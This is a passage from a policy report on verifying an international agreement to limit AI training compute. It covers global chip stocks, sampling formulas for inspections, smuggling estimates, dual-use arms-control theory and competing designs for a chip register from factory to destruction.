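The first row is falsely reassuring, because a fixed limit on operations permits more capable models every year. Koopmanschap and Barten say an agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same dangers. A lower threshold would cover stocks that were too small to matter when the agreement began. A ban on research into more efficient methods might slow this down, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't say by how much.

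Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to erode many controls on compute over time. They suggest that the controls may mainly affect when a capability spreads, and that society should use its larger, governable stock of chips to prepare defences before then. On that view, the hidden stock's shrinking share helps even when that stock can reach a fixed level of ability, because the defenders have far more compute than the cheat. It helps less with dangers that favour the attacker, such as a new pathogen, where one success may be enough.

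### What inspectors gain from objects that last

Inspectors can count the chips in a hall exactly, as they count missiles, so a thief cannot hide small losses in measurement error as he could at the large plutonium plant.

Inspectors can also tag a chip, seal it in a rack that the owner has switched off, and return years later to check that it is the same chip and that the seal is intact. If the first team made a mistake, the second can correct it. Nobody can measure a precursor after it has become ink or nerve agent, so its material balance depends on proper measurements made at the time.

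A hidden data centre has to stay hidden for as long as its owner wants to use it, which gives other states repeated chances to find it. If they had a one-in-five chance each year, they would have about a 49 per cent chance of finding it within three years and a 79 per cent chance within seven. This assumes that each year's chance is independent, which is optimistic, because a site that satellite searches miss once may be missed again. Repeated chances help most against a programme that needs its chips for years, for example to run many copies of a model, and help little against one that needs only a single month-long run.

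Durability can also limit the search to one period. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement controls all new chips, hidden capacity needs to be detected only when states join, because no new chips can reach hidden sites later. In the stock equation, later deliveries to the hidden stock are then zero, so the number of hidden chips can only fall. This requires nearly complete control over new supply. Any hidden chips that the first search misses also remain in place, and they become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

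Uncertainty about chip lifetimes also makes the declared stock harder to verify. Suppose an operator with 100,000 declared chips reports that 9,000 failed this year. That would seem normal to someone who knows only the figure from Meta's run. But if the true rate is the 0.82 per cent seen on Delta, only 820 failed and the other 8,180 may be working somewhere else. Unexplained failures could then hide diverted chips, just as measurement error can hide diverted material at a plutonium plant. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm the failures, as the Iran deal required for centrifuges.

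### Could a supplier withhold repairs or software?

A data centre uses up other parts even if its chips last. Fans, power supplies, cables and memory fail and need replacing. If the replacements came only from a few suppliers, an embargo on those parts could work even when an embargo on chips no longer did.

The evidence for this is thin. *ReviveMoE* cites a report by IBM that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. If failed units were never repaired or replaced, a cluster would have 48 per cent of its units left after three years at the lower rate, and 16 per cent at the higher rate. An embargo on repairs would then be highly effective. However, IBM's figure covers all hardware failures, not just dead chips, and some repairs may need only a cable or a power supply that any electronics dealer sells.

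A programme that expects an embargo can also prepare for one. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projects from Delta's error records that a large cluster needs 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to keep a job running through GPU failures. An owner who has bought spares for that purpose already has a stock of parts to use during an embargo. When the spares run out, technicians can combine parts from two broken servers to make one that works. The Iran deal capped spare centrifuges for a similar reason, and an agreement on chips could likewise count spare processors and memory, though counting fans and cables would hardly be worth the trouble.

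Software support runs out more slowly. According to Zeoli, Nvidia's main programming platform, CUDA, dropped support for the V100's generation in August 2025, eight years after that generation launched. V100 owners could keep using the older version, but they had to do without new features or adapt them themselves. A government with good programmers could probably do this for years. Withholding software also works poorly because software is as easy to copy as model weights, and one leaked update can serve every chip of the same type.

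A supplier would have more power if the chip did not work without something that only the supplier could issue. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a scheme, called offline licensing, in which the chip's built-in software disables the chip unless it has a current licence from a regulator. If each licence covered a fixed number of operations, it would be used up much as uranium feed is, and a regulator could stop a programme by not renewing the licence. This would work only if the chip had the lock before it was hidden and the owner could not remove it. A state that already has 100,000 hidden chips without the lock has no reason to install it.

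## What changes when the equipment is mass-produced and has many lawful uses?

The CFE treaty had the largest of the earlier item accounts, with limits that allowed about 158,000 pieces of equipment. By the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million AI chips, more than a hundred times as many. Most belong to companies that use them for ordinary business.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

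Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from Epoch AI, give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The facilities Epoch AI had located held only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. It had looked only for large sites, so a wider search would probably find more.

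These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million, or 5.5 per cent. The number of physical chips happened to be similar, as the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

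The number of chips won't stay close to the number of H100-equivalents for long. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it supplies to Google, and Epoch AI rates them at 2 million H100-equivalents. If the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold over 2026, as it did in the year to November, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, provided by a smaller number of chips.

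These figures are all estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. The totals leave out smaller makers and include retired chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is very rough, because an error of 5 per cent in the world total would be a million chips.

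The number of owners is more manageable. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The CFE treaty needed lists from 22 governments to cover far fewer items.

### How many entries would inspectors have to check?

Suppose that a share f of the entries on a list of chips is false, for example because the chip is not where its owner reported it. If inspectors check n entries at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

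1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the entries in a list of chips are false, checking 300 entries at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. That chance is practically the same for a list of 20 million chips as for a list of one million.

But 1 per cent of 20 million is 200,000 chips, enough for two very large clusters. An inspector who worries about a cluster of a given size needs to fix the number of false entries, N, instead of their share. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, did this in a plan for checking chips exported from the United States. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) gives the number of checks as

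n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of chips on the list and p the confidence required. For 10,000 missing chips out of a million and 90 per cent confidence, that is 229 checks. At 95 per cent confidence, the two aims compare as follows:

| Chips on the list | Checks to find 1% of entries false | Checks to find 10,000 entries false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 300 |
| 10 million | 300 | 3,000 |
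| 20 million | 300 | 6,000 |
| 50 million | 300 | 15,000 |

The length of the list matters, but even 15,000 checks are affordable. CNAS proposed that owners mail the selected chips to a government office, with too little notice to fetch a chip from another country. It estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would cost about $11.8 million, or as much as about 350 H100s at their release price of $34,000 each.

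A rival state is unlikely to send its chips to an American office, and if inspectors have to travel, the number of sites matters as well. Suppose 20 million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and all 10,000 false entries are at one site. Inspectors who check every chip at ten randomly chosen sites make 200,000 checks but have only a 1 per cent chance of visiting the site with the false entries. Checking 6,000 chips picked at random from the whole list gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, but they have to visit nearly every site. Remote checks would avoid the travel, provided an owner could not pass a check for a chip that was not at its listed site.

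Inspectors could use such a method to check whether the entries on a very long list are correct, but not whether the list is complete, because a random draw from the list can't select a chip that is missing from it.

### Why finding hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring known chips would still work when a smaller cluster becomes enough to break an agreement, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually. They expect that tracking new chips would also still work, because those chips come from only a few factories. But hidden chips get harder to find as the cluster shrinks, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

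A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that power. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of other commercial customers each draw a similar amount of power. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

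They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide them. They think inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Both judgements are uncertain, because the first depends on that single test and intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10^27 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^25. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets it at 10^24. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit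 speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year, so the smallest cluster that could break each limit within a year is:

| Limit on a training run | Proposal | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* | 80,000 |
| 10^25 operations | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 800 |
| 10^24 operations | *An International Agreement* | 80 |

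Satellites have a fair chance of finding the first cluster and almost none of finding the third. An agreement with a strict limit would therefore need to keep chips from going missing or rely on informants and spies to find them. Better algorithms make the problem worse because they push the limit down over time. Koopmanschap and Barten think progress on the other two tasks may be easier, so they do not conclude that researchers should put most of their effort into detection.

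### What smuggling shows about lost chips

American export controls provide some evidence of how well chips stay where sellers send them. In 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled chips into China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Part of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that such data are probably unreliable.

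The most detailed recent estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is higher still. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

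Customs records allow a crude version of the material balance. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 H100s, or fewer if the price includes the rest of the server. Customs offices can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, and Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

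The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s is about 3 per cent of the world's total. Whether that is a lot depends on the purpose of the controls. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could do much to close the gap in computing power between Chinese companies and the largest American ones, which the US government wants to preserve. But 3 per cent is a lot for an agreement that limits training runs, because that many chips would fill six clusters of 100,000.

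The smugglers broke American law, not an AI agreement, and China could declare the chips if it joined one. But the estimates indicate that sellers and governments lost track of a very large number of chips while nobody kept a common list. If such a list had shown all 660,000 at addresses outside China, about 90 random checks of the list would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

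### Holding a chip is no evidence of intent

An inspector who finds an undeclared missile has found a violation, but declared chips reveal almost nothing about what their owner intends. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three main uses of the chips that the largest American companies own: renting them to customers, running the companies' own AI laboratories, and powering products such as Google's search engine and the systems that choose advertisements for Meta's users. Epoch AI cannot tell which of the three uses the most computing power.

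The owner of a chip is often not its user, either. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use to train and run their models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Even with a complete list of owners, inspectors would not know who used a given chip last month.

Switching to a forbidden task is also easier with chips than with centrifuges. To go from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium, an operator has to feed the material through the machines again and may have to rearrange the cascades, and inspectors can take samples of the gas. A data centre operator just loads a different program. The same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions until Friday evening and to train a model over the weekend, though not every data centre is equally suited to both. To notice the switch, inspectors would have to tell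 one kind of computation from another.

### Which chips would the agreement cover?

A treaty definition of a tank based on its weight and gun will work for decades, but a definition of an AI chip goes out of date much faster, as American export rules have shown since 2022.

The first version of those rules covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the US government stopped considering connection speed and set a limit on arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. That limit also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China.

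Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it was well suited to running trained models. The US government restricted that chip too in April 2025, but in January 2026 it began to consider licences for chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, which does 16-bit arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

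Some of these changes were political, but others followed from the technology. A rule that measures one feature of a chip gives designers a reason to improve the others. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference capacity that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

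A fixed performance threshold also covers more ordinary hardware every year. According to Epoch AI, the performance of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If gaming cards improve at the same rate, the successor to a card with a quarter of the threshold speed today will exceed the threshold in three years. Raising the threshold works for an export control, whose purpose is to keep a rival behind, but it isn't safe for an agreement against dangerous models while algorithms keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators. They leave open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement, though they expect new methods of training over slow connections to make this easier.

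The parties would therefore need a quick way to revise the definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules, but its members did not add chemicals through it until 2019, 22 years after the Convention took effect. Chip rules would need revision every year or two, and each time governments could argue about which country's companies the changes favoured.

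### Why some dual-use technologies escape arms control

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain this difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and civilian economy.

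If the two uses look alike, inspectors need intrusive access to detect cheating. If the technology is also deeply integrated, that access will expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. A state then has to choose between inspections too weak to detect cheating and inspections that endanger its security, and it may prefer to have no agreement.

| | Little integration | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
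| Uses easy to tell apart | Light inspection is enough | Light inspection is enough, and other secrets stay safe |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Inspection must be intrusive but exposes little else | Inspection must be intrusive and exposes a great deal |

Vaynman and Volpe expect cooperation to fail when a technology falls in the bottom right cell. Enrichment plants seem to belong in the bottom left. The same centrifuges serve both civilian and military uses, but the plants are few and make one product, so inspectors can examine them closely without learning much about the rest of the economy. AI chips appear to belong in the bottom right. One data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an army, and its machines hold the customers' data and the developers' model weights.

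Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear model for AI largely because AI's peaceful and harmful uses are so hard to tell apart. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and they regard those two steps as having no peaceful purpose. That goes too far, since Japan built its Rokkasho plant to recover plutonium for power stations, but they are right that AI lacks even this imperfect dividing line. An AI system that helps chemists design a medicine could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. They would rather have states agree on rules of conduct, such as giving notice of large training runs, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to do for dangerous manoeuvres. If the states did not trust one another, somebody would still have to check for large unannounced runs, which brings back the problem of monitoring chips.

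An AI Frontiers article objects more broadly that governments could restrict nuclear technology without holding back most of the economy, because nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI may be useful in nearly every industry. It adds that AI's strategic value increases gradually, whereas a state either has a nuclear bomb or does not. The article recommends international standards like those for civil aviation and would leave most control to the bodies that already regulate each use.

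### Counting only the large clusters

The case for accounting is also stronger because AI's value grows gradually with the number of chips. One missing chip does no harm and a few hundred may do little, so inspectors can tolerate losses that would be alarming if they were counting bombs. CNAS says its own plan needs to detect only large-scale smuggling. The plan would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as they remained a small part of the market. If an agreement covered only sites above 10 megawatts, inspectors would never visit most businesses that use AI.

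As a share of the stock, though, the tolerance for chips is no looser than for nuclear material. A cluster of 10,000 chips is 0.05 per cent of a stock of 20 million. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is 0.1 per cent of the throughput of a plant that handles eight tonnes a year. Chips have the advantage that inspectors can count them without measurement error.

Counting only large clusters works best under a loose limit. Under the limit of 10^24 operations, many university laboratories could afford clusters larger than the ones that matter. Even the looser proposals would cover more than giant sites. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10^17 operations a second, the rated 16-bit speed of about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* above 10^18. An owner could also bring together chips from many small sites, so a register would have to list chips at sites that inspectors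 never visit.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and calls it outdated to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers can now make large gains through better algorithms. It still recommends compute thresholds as one layer of control, alongside checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud.

### Few companies can make the chips

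Mass production of AI chips still depends on a few companies. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain relies on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all of the fast memory the chips need. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today. If simpler factories ever became good enough, they would still be easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

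China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs chips that Chinese factories can make without TSMC, and according to Epoch AI these made up about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. This weakens American export controls, which cannot reach factories inside China, and supports AI Frontiers' warning that the current concentration will not last.

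This would be less of a problem under an agreement that included China, since Beijing could declare Huawei's suppliers and let inspectors into their factories. The inspectors could then record how many chips those few factories made and who received them.

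## How would an agreement keep a register of chips from factory to destruction?

A chip register would list every covered chip with its identity, owner and location, from the day the factory finished it until inspectors watched it being destroyed. No international body keeps such a list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most complete legal text for one, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

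### One chip from wafer to scrap

The chip starts as one of dozens of identical processors that a factory prints on a silicon disc called a wafer. The factory tests the processors, cuts the wafer apart and discards the processors that don't work. Monitoring under the draft begins at the factory, and an early plan for chip accounts in Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification suggests how inspectors could do it. Instruments on the machines would count their output, auditors would track the factory's purchases of materials, and everything leaving the site would pass through a monitored gate.

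A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory an AI chip needs to keep its arithmetic units supplied with data. The draft agreement also covers the factories that make this memory. It makes sense to register the chip once the package is finished, since many processors fail before then.

Each chip's entry in the register needs an identifier that nobody can transfer to another chip. A printed serial number would not suffice, because a state could engrave the same number on a dummy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests using a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, or tiny manufacturing irregularities that serve as a fingerprint. With a key, the inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the signature identifies the chip. Nvidia's H100 already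 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand tampering by a well-equipped government. Anyone who extracted the key could use it in a cheap substitute at the declared site while the real chip worked elsewhere.

When the manufacturer sells the chip, the draft agreement requires 14 days' notice before the chip is moved. The technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. The body normally approves sales between member states and refuses sales to outsiders. The buyer installs the chip in a declared data centre, which inspectors should be able to reach within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. The state updates its register at least every 90 days with the chips' type, number, location and identifiers, and how they are connected.

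An operator could still evade a check by claiming that the chip an inspector asked for had just been shipped. Baker proposes that operators hold each chip for a minimum period after receiving it, so that inspectors always have time to see it before it is sent on.

Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have supervised its destruction and the technical body has a certificate. Owners may not salvage its parts without permission. Baker also mentions a cheaper alternative, storing old chips until they are obsolete. That would be risky because better algorithms can make an old chip more useful every year.

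### A year in the ledger

For a whole country, the register adds up in the same way as the item accounts of earlier treaties:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified destruction

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Entry | Chips | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 | Last year's closing stock or, in the first year, declarations and old sales records |
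| Production | + 120,000 | Wafers, rejected processors, deliveries of memory, goods leaving the plant |
| Imports | + 60,000 | The same identities leaving other countries' registers |
| Exports | − 30,000 | The same identities arriving in other countries' registers |
| Verified destruction | − 10,000 | Certificates from supervised destruction |
| Closing stock | 540,000 | Random checks of chips at their listed sites |

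Imports and exports are the easiest entries to check if the trading partners are also members, because both governments would have to make the same false entry to hide a discrepancy. Destruction is nearly as easy to check if inspectors were present.

To check the closing stock, inspectors draw entries from the register at random and ask to see those chips. If 1,500 of the 540,000 were missing, about 1,080 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The register would also show who last held it. In a uranium account, the material unaccounted for is only a quantity, and nobody can identify the particular kilograms.

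Baker calculates that even with 2.5 billion chips in the world, 58,000 checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation that needed 100,000 chips, and 580,000 checks would give the same chance of catching one that needed 10,000. For comparison, the IAEA verifies about 25,000 seals a year and, on Baker's assumptions, about 140,000 other items.

Production is harder to check, because only the factory knows how many processors on each wafer work. Suppose it used 2,500 wafers with 60 processors each, 150,000 in all, and reported that 80 per cent of them worked. That gives the 120,000 in the table. If 85 per cent really worked, the factory could hide the other 7,500 working processors. The share that work varies between designs and usually improves with practice, so an outsider can't calculate what the true figure should have been.

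Inspectors could require the factory to keep its rejects. There should be 30,000 of them, and a factory that had hidden 7,500 good processors would have only 22,500. It could fill the gap with dummies or with scrap from another product, so inspectors would need to examine a sample.

Inspectors can use the memory as a second check. If each chip takes six stacks, the declared production used 720,000 stacks, and another 7,500 chips would need 45,000 more. The memory makers' delivery records would show the difference. At this one step, inspectors have something like the thiodiglycol account, because each stack goes into a single chip and stays there. Some stacks are ruined during packaging, so the plant would have to keep those too. A country that made its own memory could falsify both sets of records, so there is good reason to monitor the memory factories directly.

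Much of this work would take place at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement that also involves the United States. The draft agreement suggests a similar arrangement for chip factories. Beijing, which claims Taiwan, would have to accept this arrangement. The draft would bar any factory that inspectors could not monitor from making AI chips.

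### The chips nobody recorded

The first year's opening stock can't be checked against an earlier count. Suppose the country in the example had 430,000 chips on 1 January, hid 30,000 and declared the other 400,000. If it then reported every purchase, sale and broken chip honestly, the closing count would match the register that year and every year after, because the hidden chips would be missing from both.

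As far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked the existing AI chips centrally. Inspectors would have nothing like South Africa's depleted uranium to work back from, and a chip carries no reliable record of its own past. Its circuits age slowly with heat and use, which might show roughly how long it ran, but not whether it ran a chatbot or trained a forbidden model. Its built-in software may count hours and errors, but an owner who has had the chip for years could have altered those counts.

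Inspectors would have to start from old sales records instead. Under the draft agreement, these would come from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies that build servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. Suppose the records show that the country in the example bought 500,000 chips before the agreement. Chip owners there declare 400,000, say they resold 60,000 abroad and claim to have scrapped the other 40,000.

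The resold chips should appear in other countries' registers, but nobody witnessed the scrapping. Failure rates don't help much, because the estimates from Delta and from Meta's training run differ so widely. If all 500,000 chips were three years old, the estimates would imply between about 12,000 and 123,000 failed chips, so a claim of 40,000 is plausible but unproven.

Smuggled chips are a different problem, because sales records list them in the wrong country. A government can look for them at home with informants, interviews and undercover purchases, but it can hardly run undercover operations in a rival's territory. The draft therefore relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to expose a secret state programme. It also suggests that governments pay owners to bring chips into monitored sites, offer them cheap electricity there, and buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them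 for use elsewhere. Payments could bring in many privately owned chips, but they won't persuade a government to give up chips it is hiding.

### Four designs compared

The published designs are not all independent. Scher co-wrote both *Mechanisms to Verify* and the draft agreement, and both cite Baker. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a global register, but it takes most of its eleven mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so the table compares only the other four designs. Belfield's design is the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

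| | Baker | Scher and Thiergart | Belfield | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Cutting-edge" AI chips, with the exact types left open | Chips that meet American export-control criteria | "State-of-the-art" data-centre chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Chips sold earlier | States declare them like new ones | Owners report them and inspectors count them | They go out of date | States declare and consolidate them within 120 days |
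| Identity | Unique identifier | Key or physical fingerprint | Unique digital ID, or one added in production | Serial number or other identifier, where available |
| Movement | Only between permitted kinds of site, under video surveillance | Seller and buyer update the register | Makers, sellers and resellers report transfers | 14 days' notice, then approval |
| Who receives the data | An international organisation | A central regulator | At first the United States and its allies | A technical body under a US–Chinese council |

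Baker lists the ways a state could obtain or hide chips, from running a secret factory to moving chips between rooms during an inspection, and describes at least two checks against each. Chips may be only in factories, data centres, storage, destruction sites or transit between them. A data-centre chip found anywhere else is a violation, regardless of its use. Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, partly because similar methods worked in nuclear arms control, but does not present it as a policy proposal. Nobody has tried it on chips.

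Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips instead of buildings, because developers may learn to combine many small data centres for one training run. They think a register of owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. Secure processors in tamper-proof enclosures would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. These processors would solve the identity problem for existing chips, but only for those that inspectors had already found.

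Belfield would begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later phases would add random audits, security features on the chips and a ban on supplying states that do not join. Each company in the supply chain would be responsible for a chip until it passed it on, so it would have a reason to check its customers. The plan is easy to start because it builds on existing export controls. But Belfield expects that China would not join at first, and the six companies' reports would not cover Huawei's chips. The register would help the allies enforce their own rules, but it would not show the United States or China whether the other was keeping an agreement.

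Belfield says little about old chips, because he expects each generation to be out of date within years or even months. That may be true for a company that has to compete with the leading developers, but a secret programme could keep using its old chips until they fail.

The draft agreement sets the lowest threshold, at 16 H100s. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit. The agreement also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, to make it harder to spread a training run over many small groups of chips. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be covered. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move smaller clusters to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

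The drafters chose 16 because that few chips would take a long time to do anything forbidden. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft begins to require approval, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

The draft's deadlines conflict, however. Its legal text gives states 120 days to find, list and consolidate every cluster above the threshold. According to an appendix, inspectors should be monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but those between 16 and 100 only in the second year. A cluster of 99 H100s can reach 10^24 operations in about 118 days, so it could complete six such runs if it stayed hidden for two years. The appendix is probably more realistic, so honest owners would have to comply with the legal deadline long before inspectors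 could find owners who hid their clusters.

Another gap is that the draft allows groups of chips below the threshold to stay outside declared sites, and governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. If a thousand buyers held 15 H100s each, 15,000 chips would be legally outside the register. The draft would forbid bringing them together, but the register would not show if someone did. The drafters decided against registering every loose chip because they expect few to remain once the clusters are listed. It would be safer to register all new chips, including those for small buyers, at the factory, which has to count them anyway.

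### Licences and location checks in 2026

American export licensing is the closest existing system to chip accounting. An exporter applies to the Commerce Department for permission to send controlled chips to a named buyer, and officials sometimes visit the buyer afterwards to check that the chips are there. But a licence covers a single sale and doesn't record what the buyer already has. Chips sold inside the United States need no export licence.

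Checks by the chip itself are at an early stage. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers Nvidia's servers. Some American lawmakers want to make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require them on controlled chips before export. It also required licence holders to report chips found in the wrong place. Any bill not enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

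These checks rely on the speed of light. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). If a server in Frankfurt sends a chip a question and receives the signed answer 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away along the cable. A chip 8,000 kilometres away in China would need at least 80 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few millionths of a second, which is too short, because a signal travels less than a kilometre in that time.) The test can prove that a chip is near a server but never that it is far away, because a nearby chip can also answer late.

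This is useful for export controls, where the main question is whether a chip has left the permitted country. It is less useful for an agreement between governments, because a state that wants to cheat can hide the chip at home. Moving it from a declared hall to a secret one 30 kilometres away adds about 0.3 milliseconds to its response time, which ordinary network delays could mask. Inspectors would need to have their own server inside the declared hall or check the chip in person. Satellite positioning is more precise but easy to fake.

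Existing chips are also a problem because, according to the draft agreement, they have no tracking software and their owners could refuse to install it. Chipmakers could bundle it with security fixes or performance improvements, which would persuade many companies to install it, but not a government with something to hide. By the draft's estimate, chip controls strong enough to replace physical monitoring will take another two to five years to develop.

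### What a register gives away

A state that lets a rival check its chips also reveals something about its strength. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that attempts to solve this problem can make it worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis helps inspectors find cheating, but it also helps them deduce secrets from data that seemed harmless when the state handed it over.

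He takes the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 as a warning. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Neither side could show by measurement how many inspections were enough. They also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

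Daley's argument is mainly about monitoring training runs, but it also applies to a register. A rival could use a list updated every 90 days to learn how fast a country is adding computing power and which sites depend on older equipment. It could also use the list to choose targets. The draft agreement presents this as an advantage, because other states could more easily disable the chips of a country that broke the rules, but that will not make the register easier for military leaders to accept.

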